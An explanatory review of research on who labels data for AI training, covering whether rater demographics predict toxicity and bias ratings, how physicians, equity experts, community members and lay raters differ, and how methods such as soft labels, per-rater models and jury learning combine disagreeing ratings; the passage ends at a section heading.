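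The ecological fallacy is the assumption that each member of a group judges as the group does on average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether knowing a rater's group helps predict their ratings in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). They used 111,780 ratings from 5,002 Americans who had judged whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model learned each rater's habits separately. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a check, they also built a version that used random groups of the same sizes.

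The model predicted no better with the real groups than with the random ones. For example, its score for women was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. Orlikowski and a partly different team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with larger language models.

The 2023 result is limited in scope. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test race, and the comments covered many subjects, so few would have concerned any one group. The model had also learned from about 20 ratings by each person, which may already have contained any information the person's group could have added. A developer about to hire a new rater does not have earlier ratings from that person.

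### How much of the variation demographics explain

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues report that raters' demographics explain 8 percent of the variation in labels for sexism. They used English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people, and a model that separated differences between tweets from differences between raters.

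The 8 percent figure seems to be a mistake. Mohammadi and colleagues report variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual raters and 0.30 for language. Models of yes-or-no labels like theirs also include an error term, fixed at about 3.29, so the tweet accounts for 79 percent of the variation, individual raters for 13 percent and the error term for 8 percent. The reported 8 percent is therefore just the error term and doesn't measure the effect of demographics. The calculation shows that the text matters far more than who reads it, and that raters differ noticeably even after the model has accounted for their demographics.

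Earlier research found clearer demographic effects. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens had 262 people rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were. Black raters scored the comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the raters' other traits and for differences between the comments.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed these ratings and found no reliable effect of race, gender, age or any other trait on its own. The main change was to allow for some individuals being stricter than others. Each person had rated about 50 comments. If a small group happened to include three lenient people, a model that ignored these individual differences would treat their roughly 150 ratings as strong evidence about the whole group. The new method shrinks weak effects towards zero by design, so it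 could have hidden a small real difference.

The reanalysis covered three other datasets. In one, Hindu raters seemed to find comments with slang and misspellings less hateful. After reading the comments, the researchers concluded that those raters had happened to receive more of the harmless ones.

Some differences did appear when the researchers combined traits with the content of the text. Women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. In another dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An analysis of age alone would have hidden these opposite patterns by averaging them.

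Maurer and colleagues tested how well such findings replicate by splitting the 4,309 raters in one dataset into two similar halves and analysing each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves. A developer who measures how Black raters judge something in one small sample should therefore check the result in another sample before basing a policy on it.

### Beliefs, experience and the question asked

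The best predictors of a rating are opinions about the text itself. In one dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, people who thought a comment should be removed rated it as more toxic, and people who were happy to see it gave it a lower toxicity rating. These opinions aren't very useful as predictors, since asking whether a comment should be removed is almost the same as asking for the rating.

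How much raters cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm was the only trait that had an effect on its own on toxicity ratings in both halves of the split dataset. Together with Sap and colleagues' results, this suggests that a rater's values predict judgments of harm better than race, gender or age does.

There is less evidence on raters' experiences because few datasets record them. Maurer and colleagues found that having been a target of toxic comments affected ratings only in combination with the rater's opinion on whether technology is good for society. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) looks instead at what people reveal about their jobs, hobbies, relationships and attitudes. It cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation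 between raters.

The wording of the question also affects how much ratings differ by race. In DIVE, Black raters gave higher scores than White raters 57 percent of the time when asked how harmful they themselves found an image, and 53 percent of the time when asked how harmful others would find it. The same people rated the same images, but the gap from an even 50 percent shrank by more than half. Developers can therefore change the influence of raters' backgrounds without hiring anyone new. Asking about others' reactions will produce more agreement, but it may lose the personal knowledge that advocates of community raters want to capture.

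If beliefs predict ratings better than race does, a developer could select raters by belief. This would avoid treating race as a stand-in for opinion, but removing everyone who scored high on racist beliefs would remove more conservatives than liberals. The developer could instead balance the panel politically, but then some raters would see little wrong with anti-Black posts. Developers who measure beliefs learn more about their raters, but they still have to decide which beliefs should count.

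### What counts as a group

These studies also depend on how researchers define race. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that datasets usually follow the American census without explaining why. They have typically counted people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as White, although many do not see themselves that way. A rating panel described as White could include both Jewish and Palestinian Americans, who might label the sentence calling Israel a racist state very differently. The American government adopted a separate category for Middle Eastern and North African people in 2024, but researchers can apply it to older datasets only if someone recorded people's descent.

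Many datasets also treat "Latino" as a race, so a Black Dominican and a White Argentine end up in the same group. Combining people with very different experiences could explain the low cohesion of Latino raters in DIVE, though the study didn't test this.

The meaning of a category can also change between countries. Australians use "Black" for Aboriginal people, and South Africans often class people of mixed ancestry separately. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of comparable White raters of calling a tweet sexist, although chance could explain the difference. But raters living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. Multiplying the two suggests that a Black rater in Africa had about a third of the odds of a White rater in Europe. A developer who knew only that Black raters were stricter would therefore misjudge how Black raters in Africa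 rate tweets.

Mickel used data from COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to test how racial categories affect a model. She trained six versions of a simple model, changing which racial groups were in the training data. Overall accuracy stayed at about 68 percent, but among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly predicted to do so ranged from 35 to 42 percent.

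Her results for smaller groups are less certain. Accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8 to 64.7 percent, but the percentages imply a test group of only about 102 people, so the difference is about three people. The experiment also changed whose records the model learned from, which is a bigger change than relabelling the same people. It shows that a broad label such as "non-White" can hide a change in the data, but it doesn't show how much harm the label does by itself.

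Mickel proposes CIRCSheets, a set of questions for anyone who publishes a dataset with racial categories. The questions include who decided each person's race, whether people could choose more than one category, and which groups the categories might hide. The last question matters for the rater studies because Mohammadi and colleagues dropped the Middle Eastern category, which had only three people, and DIVE did not recruit for one. As a result, neither study can show how Middle Eastern raters differ from others.

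### What developers ask about raters

Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, offer a similar list of questions about raters themselves, covering everything from the wording of the task to the release of the data. They argue that developers should stop treating raters as interchangeable, and that living through a problem can be a form of expertise. Their questions on choosing raters include:

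- Should some perspectives have priority, and how did you find people who hold them?
- Would some perspectives be harmful to include, and how did you screen them out?
- Did you select people by demographic traits?
- Does the panel include the communities that the model will affect?

They illustrate the list with an invented project to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. Its developers recruit people who have experienced online harassment, make sure at least a tenth are over 65, and reject anyone who fails to label several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. They don't set quotas for race, because racial categories differ across the regions the raters come from.

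This fits the evidence above fairly well, since it selects for relevant experience instead of assuming that everyone in a group has it. Supporters of neutrality would probably object to the first two questions because they invite developers to favour some views and exclude others. But every way of recruiting raters does this to some extent, and a written answer lets others see it.

Díaz and colleagues also connect the choice of raters to pay. They cite research that found a median wage of about $2 an hour on two rating platforms. A developer who pays that little is in effect selecting people who can't find better work, whatever quotas the project sets.

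In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang surveyed 44 people who build AI systems and interviewed 16. Most recognised that raters' backgrounds could affect a dataset, but few considered this when recruiting. Wang (2023) explains in a summary of the study that many hired through outside companies and, like some curators of fair datasets, found it hard to learn who their raters were. Deadlines and costs also took priority over diversity. Some thought diversity was irrelevant because their tasks had objectively correct answers. Others saw differences between raters as bias and wrote stricter guidelines to remove them, a practice that *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) also criticises.

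Strict guidelines are a sensible way to get figures such as median wealth right, but they would be a mistake for judging the remark "You're so articulate" if they trained Black raters to ignore what they had noticed. The survey is small and predates today's chatbots, so it shows how these people reasoned but not how common each reason is now.

More recent reviews suggest that researchers have changed only part of this. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) examined research presented at seven major conferences from 2020 to 2025, and argue that the field still too often treats disagreement as noise. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language research published between 2018 and 2025, found clear progress in reporting how many raters took part, where researchers recruited them and what expertise they had. But papers still often leave out raters' demographics, pay and training, and how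 much they agreed. Without that information and each rater's individual ratings, nobody can check whether a different panel would have produced different labels.

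## What specialists, community members and lay people each notice

A physician may know that a formula for kidney function is out of date, and a Black professional may notice the surprise in "You're so articulate". Whether specialist training or community membership reveals more harm may therefore depend on the task. Researchers can test this by giving the same material to different groups.

Studies comparing these groups usually count how often each one reports a problem, not how often it is right. If ten of 100 answers contain a real error, one rater might flag 8 answers and be right about 6, while another flags 43 and is right about 8. The second rater catches more errors but raises 35 false alarms, against 2 for the first. To measure raters' accuracy this way, researchers need to know which answers contain errors, and for bias and harm they often don't.

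### Three groups judge the same medical answers

Pfohl and colleagues recruited 282 raters for *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, their study of Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Eleven were physicians, and nine were health equity experts, who work on avoidable differences in health between groups and came from fields such as epidemiology and social work. Five of the nine also had medical training. The other 262 were American consumers with no training in either field, recruited to match the population by age and ethnicity. The researchers did not choose anyone for belonging to a particular community, so the study mainly compares two kinds of specialist with the public.

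The rating guidelines named six kinds of bias. An answer could:

- be inaccurate for some groups
- leave out some groups' experiences
- use stereotypes
- omit structural explanations for unequal health, such as poor access to clinics
- fail to challenge a biased assumption in the question
- lead to some groups missing out on care or information

Someone who rejects the structural account of racism might not count a missing structural explanation as bias, but the guidelines counted it as bias before anyone started rating.

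Raters used three rubrics, or sets of questions: one for judging whether a single answer was biased, one for choosing the less biased of two answers, and one for comparing answers to two questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race. With the third, they first said whether the ideal answers should differ. For example, an estimate of kidney function should be the same for a Black and a White patient, but the most likely cause of a fever may depend on the country. The researchers collected 17,099 ratings in all.

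All three groups rated answers to the same 240 questions, of which 140 were ordinary medical questions and 100 were meant to provoke biased answers.

| Rater group | Ratings that reported bias | Answers labelled biased by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.8% | 4 of 238 |
| Health equity experts | 22.0% | 19 of 238 |
| Consumers | 42.9% | 50 of 238 |

Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68 percent of their ratings, compared with 22 percent for those aged 65 and over. The age groups differed most over stereotypes, missing structural explanations and left-out experiences. In DIVE, by contrast, the youngest and oldest raters barely differed in how harmful they found images.

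Black consumers reported bias in 59 percent of their ratings and White consumers in 37 percent. Adjusted for age and gender, the odds of reporting bias were still about 1.8 times as high for Black consumers. But each person rated only three answers, so the figure for Black consumers comes from 33 people. The analysis also appears to treat each person's three ratings as independent, which can make a group difference look more certain than it is, as Maurer and colleagues found with offensive comments.

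Consumers reported the most bias but agreed little on which answers were biased. Pfohl and colleagues measured agreement beyond chance using Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.02 for consumers, 0.09 for physicians and 0.12 for equity experts. Pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on about 87 percent of answers, but physicians chose "no bias" so often that chance alone would produce about 86 percent. The researchers suggest that consumers may have brought a wider range of perspectives, or may have reported bias out of caution when a question was beyond their expertise. The low agreement is consistent with either explanation.

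### Why the gap depends on the questions

The gap between the two kinds of specialist disappeared on EquityMedQA, the researchers' collection of seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers. Equity experts reported bias in 12.6 percent of these answers and physicians in 14.1 percent. On a large set of ordinary health questions, equity experts reported bias only 3.0 percent of the time, less often than physicians, so the equity experts were not simply stricter.

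The way the researchers wrote the questions may be part of the explanation. For the largest of the seven sets, Med-PaLM 2 generated variations on 121 questions whose answers at least one physician had flagged in an earlier round. The set therefore started from problems that physicians notice, and physicians reported more bias in it than equity experts did. Another set, on American health disparities, drew on a list of harms from Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable. In that set, the equity experts were more likely to report inaccuracy and the omission of people's experiences. A test built from one group's concerns may make that group look the most perceptive.

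The small number of specialists also matters, because one person's rating habits could noticeably change the result for a whole set. One physician rated 3,006 items and another rated 96, and most answers got a single rating from each kind of specialist.

The equity experts also saw more differences between models. On ordinary health questions, they judged Med-PaLM 2's answer less biased than its predecessor's 19.3 percent of the time and more biased 2.0 percent of the time. Physicians did so 2.9 and 1.1 percent of the time, and called the rest ties. Both groups favoured Med-PaLM 2 more often than its predecessor, but a developer using these judgements as preference data would get about five times as many usable comparisons from the equity experts.

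### Known errors that most raters missed

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that they had no "ground truth" to check the ratings against. The closest substitute is the set of nine questions from Omiye and colleagues, because specialists already know which claims about race in the answers to those questions are false. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer.

Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim that Black and White skin differ in thickness, and only one of the five raters in each group flagged it. The older model had correctly answered that skin colour is unrelated to thickness. When the equity experts compared the two answers, two judged the false one less biased and only one preferred the correct one. Most raters also reported no bias in answers that recommended kidney calculators with a multiplier for Black patients. Med-PaLM 2 gave this multiplier as 1.210 instead of the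 correct 1.159.

Neither kind of training was enough here. Skin or kidney specialists might have done better than these physicians, who worked in family, general, internal and emergency medicine. The physicians typically took about a minute on each item, and the rubric covered bias, which a busy doctor may not connect with an old formula. The physicians in Omiye and colleagues' study caught such claims, but they were looking for them. Telling raters exactly which errors to look for may matter more than choosing between physicians and equity experts.

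Consumers did not rate these nine questions, so nobody can tell whether their many reports of bias would have included the real errors. A better experiment would mix sound answers with answers containing planted errors, some technical and some insulting. If all three groups rated them, researchers could count the errors each group caught and the false alarms it raised.

### How later medical studies divided the work

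Later studies have also combined clinicians and lay people, but often gave them different questions. For *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a test of medical knowledge in African settings, clinicians judged whether answers were correct, harmful or incomplete. Non-clinicians judged whether they were relevant, helpful and suited to the local context, and the researchers used the judgement about local context as their measure of bias. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated the accuracy and potential harm of answers to patients' questions, while ten lay people rated how clear, usable and trustworthy they were. Dividing the questions this way is sensible, since few lay people can check a dose, but it relies on an assumption about what each group can notice, which the studies therefore can't test.

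In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, specialists in LGBTQIA+ health helped write the criteria, and reviewers then applied them. The standard for safety was what a clinician would recommend. This standard gives reviewers a fairly clear right answer, but that answer can be wrong when clinicians are wrong, as they were about the kidney multiplier.

In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, people who had lived through problems such as partner violence or suicidal thoughts rated a chatbot's responses to cases based on their own accounts. They are the best judges of whether a response captured their experience, although a clinician may be better at judging how much danger someone is in.

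Young and Matthews tested for equal treatment, so they did not need raters to define bias. Equal treatment works well as a standard for pain relief, but it can't reveal an error that affects everyone equally, such as a dose that is too low for every patient.

### Two Chicago residents and two students

The best example of local knowledge is a study of gang violence, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019). Four people labelled 1,851 tweets that contained pictures, posted by young people with gang ties in Chicago. Two of the labellers were Black residents recommended by a local violence prevention organisation, where one was an outreach worker. The other two were social work students, one Black and one White. The students learned about the area's gangs, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and practised on 100 posts. The researchers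 gave the residents no definitions because they wanted to learn the residents' own.

The two residents labelled 13.4 and 20.3 percent of the tweets as aggressive, while the two students labelled only 2.9 and 4.8 percent. In about 95 percent of the cases where the pairs disagreed about aggression, the residents saw it and the students did not. Interviews showed that the difference came from the residents' local knowledge. The residents could tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. They also recognised a handmade card as sent from prison, and knew that the faces in a drawing were local rappers who had been killed.

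Adding more students would probably not have helped, because a hand sign in the picture did not make either student more likely to see aggression. The Black student's labels were also much closer to the White student's than to the residents'. One person is only an illustration, but this suggests that the relevant knowledge came from living in the area and not from being Black. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) similarly reports that the project's computer scientists were puzzled by photographs of people holding guns by an extended ammunition clip, until they learned that the clip was a status symbol.

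The pair of residents and the pair of students labelled grief and loss at similar rates. When the two pairs disagreed about drug use in a picture that showed a joint, the students were almost always the ones who applied the label.

It is harder to say who was right about aggression. Patton and colleagues doubt that each tweet has a single correct label. They suggest that the residents may have labelled more tweets aggressive because a missed threat could get someone they know killed, and that the students may have held back to avoid stereotyping Black teenagers. If so, the two groups differed over which mistake is worse, and local knowledge alone cannot settle that. False alarms also do harm. The researchers cite a case in New York in which misread gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men. Patton and colleagues did not check whether violence followed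 the tweets that the residents flagged, which would have been the most useful test. The two residents also disagreed with each other about aggression in 13.4 percent of the tweets.

### When outsiders report more harm

Outsiders sometimes report more harm to a group than its own members do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares ratings of toxic content by members of the group it targets with ratings by other people. Outsiders gave lower toxicity scores than members did to content about Asian people, but higher scores to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The paper uses "missed harm" for content that members find harmful but outsiders do not, and "amplified harm" for content that outsiders find harmful but members consider benign. Both terms take the members' judgement as correct, whereas the ratings alone show only that members and outsiders disagree.

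Expertise can also lower the number of reports. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study by Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had received training. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) describes these experts as feminist and anti-racist activists, so they are unlikely to have labelled less text because they cared less about hate speech. They may have been better at recognising harmless uses of offensive words. The same explanation would fit the high rate of reports from consumers in Pfohl and colleagues' study, but researchers would need agreed correct labels to confirm it in either case.

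The instructions given to raters can affect harm ratings more than the choice of raters does. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), raters with relevant lived experience felt more connection to the content than other raters but did not differ significantly in how harmful they found it. Prompting raters to draw on their own experience raised harm ratings by 0.28 points among people with lived experience and by 0.40 points among those without it. A developer who recruits community members but gives them a standard form may therefore get much the same labels as from other raters. The higher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, though, because the prompt may also lead people to see harm where there is none.

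### Members who did not know the facts

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a task for which community membership alone was not enough. The researchers studied nine ethnic groups that live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the people known as Hani in China and Akha in Thailand. A model might correctly answer "yes" when asked whether the Hani and Akha share a culture, then write an account of that culture that denies any connection across the border. The researchers found that 10.1 percent of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese answers reduced a group to a minority within one country.

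An AI judge scored all the answers, and one human rater per group scored 16 of them as a check. At first the researchers accepted raters who belonged to the group or had trained in ethnology. They found that members did not reliably know the facts in question, because people can know their own village's customs well without knowing the group's history or language ties across the border. They then required both membership and training.

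This makes sense when the task involves spotting omissions. Anyone can object to an insult, but a rater has to know about the Akha in Thailand to notice that an answer about the Hani has left them out.

Sun and colleagues don't report how often members lacked the knowledge, so the size of the problem is unknown. Raters scored the answers against "Knowledge Cards", which the lead author compiled from published research. People with community ties or regional expertise reviewed the cards. That standard favours people who have read the research. A member whose grandparents told a different story about the group's origins might seem uninformed, even if the researchers who wrote the published account had never heard that story.

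### Letting community members explain

Das, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, asked community members for explanations as well as labels. They worked with 11 Hindus and 11 members of the Chakma, an Indigenous people, in Bangladesh, where most people are Bengali Muslims. For a month, the participants used private online groups to share posts they found insensitive, explain why, and build on one another's comments. This method is closer than rating alone to what standpoint theory recommends. The discussions produced 132 examples with explanations, which GPT-4 could then look up when judging a post.

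In one post, a Bengali user told people who wanted the army out of the Chittagong hills, where many Chakma live, that they didn't know how little they knew. On its own, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful in the post. When given the community's explanations, it called the post potentially dismissive and suggested an invitation to discuss the matter instead. The suggested version changed the tone but not the opinion, which might reassure a supporter of neutrality worried about a moderator policing opinions on the army.

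Two experts reviewed GPT-4's responses to ten posts, generated with and without the explanations. One was a Hindu with a qualification in Hindu scripture, and the other was an advocate for Indigenous rights from the ethnic minority community, so both were community members as well as specialists. They generally preferred the responses that used the explanations, but they also found faults. The Hindu reviewer noted that one response translated a verse about idols literally, when Hindu traditions interpret it differently. Both responses to another post objected to an offensive term for Indigenous people but did not address a sexual insult aimed at Indigenous women.

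A more basic weakness of the evaluation is that the test posts came from the same collection that GPT-4 searched, so it could find the community's explanation of the post it was judging. The collection also contained only posts that a participant had found insensitive. The study therefore can't show how the system handles new posts, or how often it would object to harmless ones. Das and colleagues acknowledge that two reviewers are too few and that their examples may not reflect differences of caste, gender and region within each community.

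One reviewer per community cannot reveal differences among its members. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people, used expert raters with different experiences of disability. Although these raters were both experts and members of the community, they systematically disagreed about whether answers showed pity, erased disabled people or denied their rights.

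## How disagreement among raters is turned into a model

A developer who recruits a diverse panel still has to combine the raters' judgements, and the rule for combining them can remove most of what the diversity added. The rule is also much easier to change than the panel, since it may be only a few lines of code.

In an invented example, 100 raters judge whether a post is offensive. Thirteen of them belong to the group the post is about, and 11 of those call it offensive, as do 20 of the other 87. The gap between real groups is usually much smaller, but a large one makes the effects of the rules easier to compare.

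### Majority vote and soft labels

Only 31 of the 100 raters call the post offensive, so majority vote labels it "not offensive". Even if all 13 group members called it offensive, 38 of the other raters would have to agree with them to change the label.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) also points out that majority-vote labels can contradict each other even when every rater is consistent. Each rater usually sees only some of the posts, so two posts containing the same insult may go to different people. If most raters of the first post object to the insult and most raters of the second don't, the model is trained on contradictory labels.

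A soft label keeps the share of raters who said yes, which is 0.31 here. During training, the model predicts a probability q, and a formula called cross-entropy measures how far q is from the soft label p:

loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

The loss is lowest when q equals p. In the example, the loss is 0.62 if the model predicts 0.31 and 1.43 if it predicts 0.01. Under majority vote, p would be 0, so training would push the model towards complete confidence that the post is harmless.

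*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the raters' distribution is the correct target whenever people disagree, and that this explains known benefits of soft labels, such as more realistic confidence. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) also uses cross-entropy to test finished models, since accuracy makes little sense without a single right answer. A model can also be given the same information by drawing one rater's label at random each time a post is used in training. If 31 percent of raters called the post "offensive", the model is trained on that label about 31 percent of the time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares this method with soft labels, using the same rater distribution for both.

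A soft label still doesn't record who disagreed. The 0.31 could come from 31 people with nothing in common or, as here, from nearly everyone in the group concerned. A website also has to decide whether to hide the post, and if it hides posts that score above 0.5, the result is the same as under majority vote.

Training a language model on preferences can also turn a 60 percent preference for one answer over another into odds of 58 to 1 that the model writes the preferred one. Suppose the same 100 people compare two answers about the post, and 31 prefer the one that calls it offensive. Under the same assumptions, the model would write the majority's answer about 3,000 times as often as the minority's. A developer can therefore keep every rating in the data and still produce a model that almost never expresses the minority's view.

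### Models that predict each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and her coauthors trained models to predict what each rater would say, and combined the predictions only at the end. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled as hate speech or not, with at least three people per post. They compared four designs:

- The baseline learned only the majority label.
- The ensemble was a separate model for each rater.
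- The multi-label model read each post once and produced 18 predictions together.
- The multi-task model also read each post once, but had a small separate part for each rater.

They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of hateful posts a model flags with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful. A perfect score is 100.

| Design | F1 for the majority label | F1 for individual raters' labels | Training time in minutes |
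|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.3 | none | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted the majority label better than the model trained on that label, and took only about two minutes longer to train. The ensemble did worst on the majority label, probably because each of its models was trained on only one person's ratings.

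Predicting each rater also gives an estimate of how contested a post is:

disagreement = (number of yes votes × number of no votes) / (number of votes)²

This score is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when the votes split evenly. The post in the example scores 0.21. The multi-task model's predictions had an average score of 0.05 when they matched the majority label and 0.17 when they didn't, so a website could send high-scoring posts to a human moderator.

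The method needs many labels from each rater. In a second dataset, 82 people labelled emotions in Reddit posts, and 29 of them supplied fewer than 1,000 labels for training. The multi-task model beat the baseline on only two of six emotions with all 82 raters, and on four, by small margins, after the researchers removed those 29. Removing raters who supplied few labels may be statistically reasonable, but it could also remove most of a minority that is hard to recruit.

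*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this problem by grouping raters who tend to agree and modelling each cluster instead of each person. This method did better than both majority vote and separate models for each rater, and it used fewer resources than the separate models. The clusters depend on how people rate, not on their race. In the example, many of the 20 outsiders who found the post offensive might end up in the same cluster as the 11 group members. That fits the evidence that beliefs predict ratings better than race does.

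None of these designs protects a minority if the last step is still a majority vote. In the example, a model that predicted all 100 raters perfectly would still label the post "not offensive", by 69 votes to 31.

### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer decide whose predicted votes count. Their method works like reserved seats on a panel, except that software fills the seats:

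1. The developer describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for example six women and six men, or six conservatives and six liberals.
2. A model predicts how every rater in the dataset would score the new comment.
3. The software repeatedly draws raters who fit the description, and averages each jury's predicted scores.
4. The verdict is the median of these averages, which limits the damage if the model is wrong about a few jurors.

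If the task is a yes-or-no label instead of a score, each jury takes a majority vote.

Suppose six of the 12 seats go to the targeted group in the example. The expected share of votes for "offensive" is:

(6 × 11/13 + 6 × 20/87) / 12 = 0.54

This is a narrow majority. If the software drew many such juries from the 100 raters, about 47 percent would have at least seven votes for "offensive", 22 percent would have a majority for "not offensive", and 31 percent would tie, so the rule for ties could decide the label.

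Gordon and colleagues' software also finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If the group had two seats, close to its share of the raters, 33 percent of the jury's votes would be expected to be for "offensive". With five seats the figure would be 49 percent, so the group would need six seats, four more than it started with, to reverse the result.

Gordon and colleagues predicted individual raters' scores with a technique borrowed from film recommendation services. Their model combines information about the comment, the rater's past scores and the rater's groups. They trained it on 107,620 comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 raters. A standard model, which makes one prediction per comment for all raters, missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and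 adding information about each person reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from information about the individual, as research on the ecological fallacy would suggest.

The standard model was less accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12 compared with 0.87 for White raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60. These results are evidence that combining everyone's ratings can misrepresent one group more than another.

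The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the original raters, and the juries changed 14 percent of the labels. The study can't show that the new labels were better, because there was no agreed standard to check them against.

Some communities might want different juries for different subjects. Gordon and colleagues suggest keeping six seats fixed and filling the other six according to the comment's subject, for instance with Black jurors for a comment about Black Lives Matter. This raises the same objections as reserved seats, although the software can also balance a jury by politics.

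### Training on one group's ratings

A developer can also train separate copies of a model on the ratings of different groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, and also compared several rules for combining ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, of whom 68 percent were White and 13 percent Black. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, such as why women are "such a pain". The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. Participants scored each answer from one to five on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers.

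Raters disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases. A high figure was likely because "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as a disagreement. An answer had about three raters on average, and three people choosing at random from five options would disagree 96 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the groups used for training, so people of the same race, gender or politics also disagreed a good deal.

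Men gave lower toxicity ratings than women, but race had no significant effect on those ratings. Black participants rated answers higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them higher than liberals did. The paper's abstract gives the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness as 27.9 percent, while the body gives it as 27 percent and uses 27.9 percent for sensitivity. The detailed results support the body and show that these percentages are changes in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself. If liberals had a 50 percent chance of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware, a 27 percent increase in the odds would give conservatives a 56 percent chance. The 44 percent increase for Black participants compared with White participants would raise a 50 percent chance to 59 percent.

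The researchers then trained seven small open models, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

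GPT-4o-mini scored the answers by a standard that differed from that of Black participants, so the last result doesn't mean that Black raters make a model less considerate. Finding out whether a model trained on their ratings suits them better would require asking them, which the study did not do. Two human experts checked the automatic scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85 percent of the time, but two people can't represent the groups in the study.

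Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of handling disagreement, all using the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each lowered the models' toxicity score compared with no training.

| Rule | What the model learned from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rater's rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating | −0.158 |
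| Random choice | One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority vote did. Part of this gain may come from having more examples, because the full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings and majority vote reduced them to one per answer. Full consensus probably left only a few hundred answers. Averaging is the more informative comparison because it also leaves one rating per answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. A majority vote on ratings of 2, 2 and 5 gives 2, while the average is 3, so the dissenting rating changes the result. But averaging doesn't keep that rating separate, so the experiment is stronger evidence for including dissenting ratings in the result than for keeping them separate.

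The outcome measured was also toxicity, not how well the models represented anyone, so a method that lowers toxicity the most could still fail to account for a group that finds the remaining answers insulting.

The technical choices mattered more than the raters' gender. Using women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, while keeping all ratings instead of taking a majority vote lowered it by 0.084. In a test that trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.139 more than GRPO, a method that has a model write several answers and rewards the better ones. A five-point rating scale also worked better than a yes-or-no scale. These results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, two of which did no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the models people use now.

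### What reward models end up favouring

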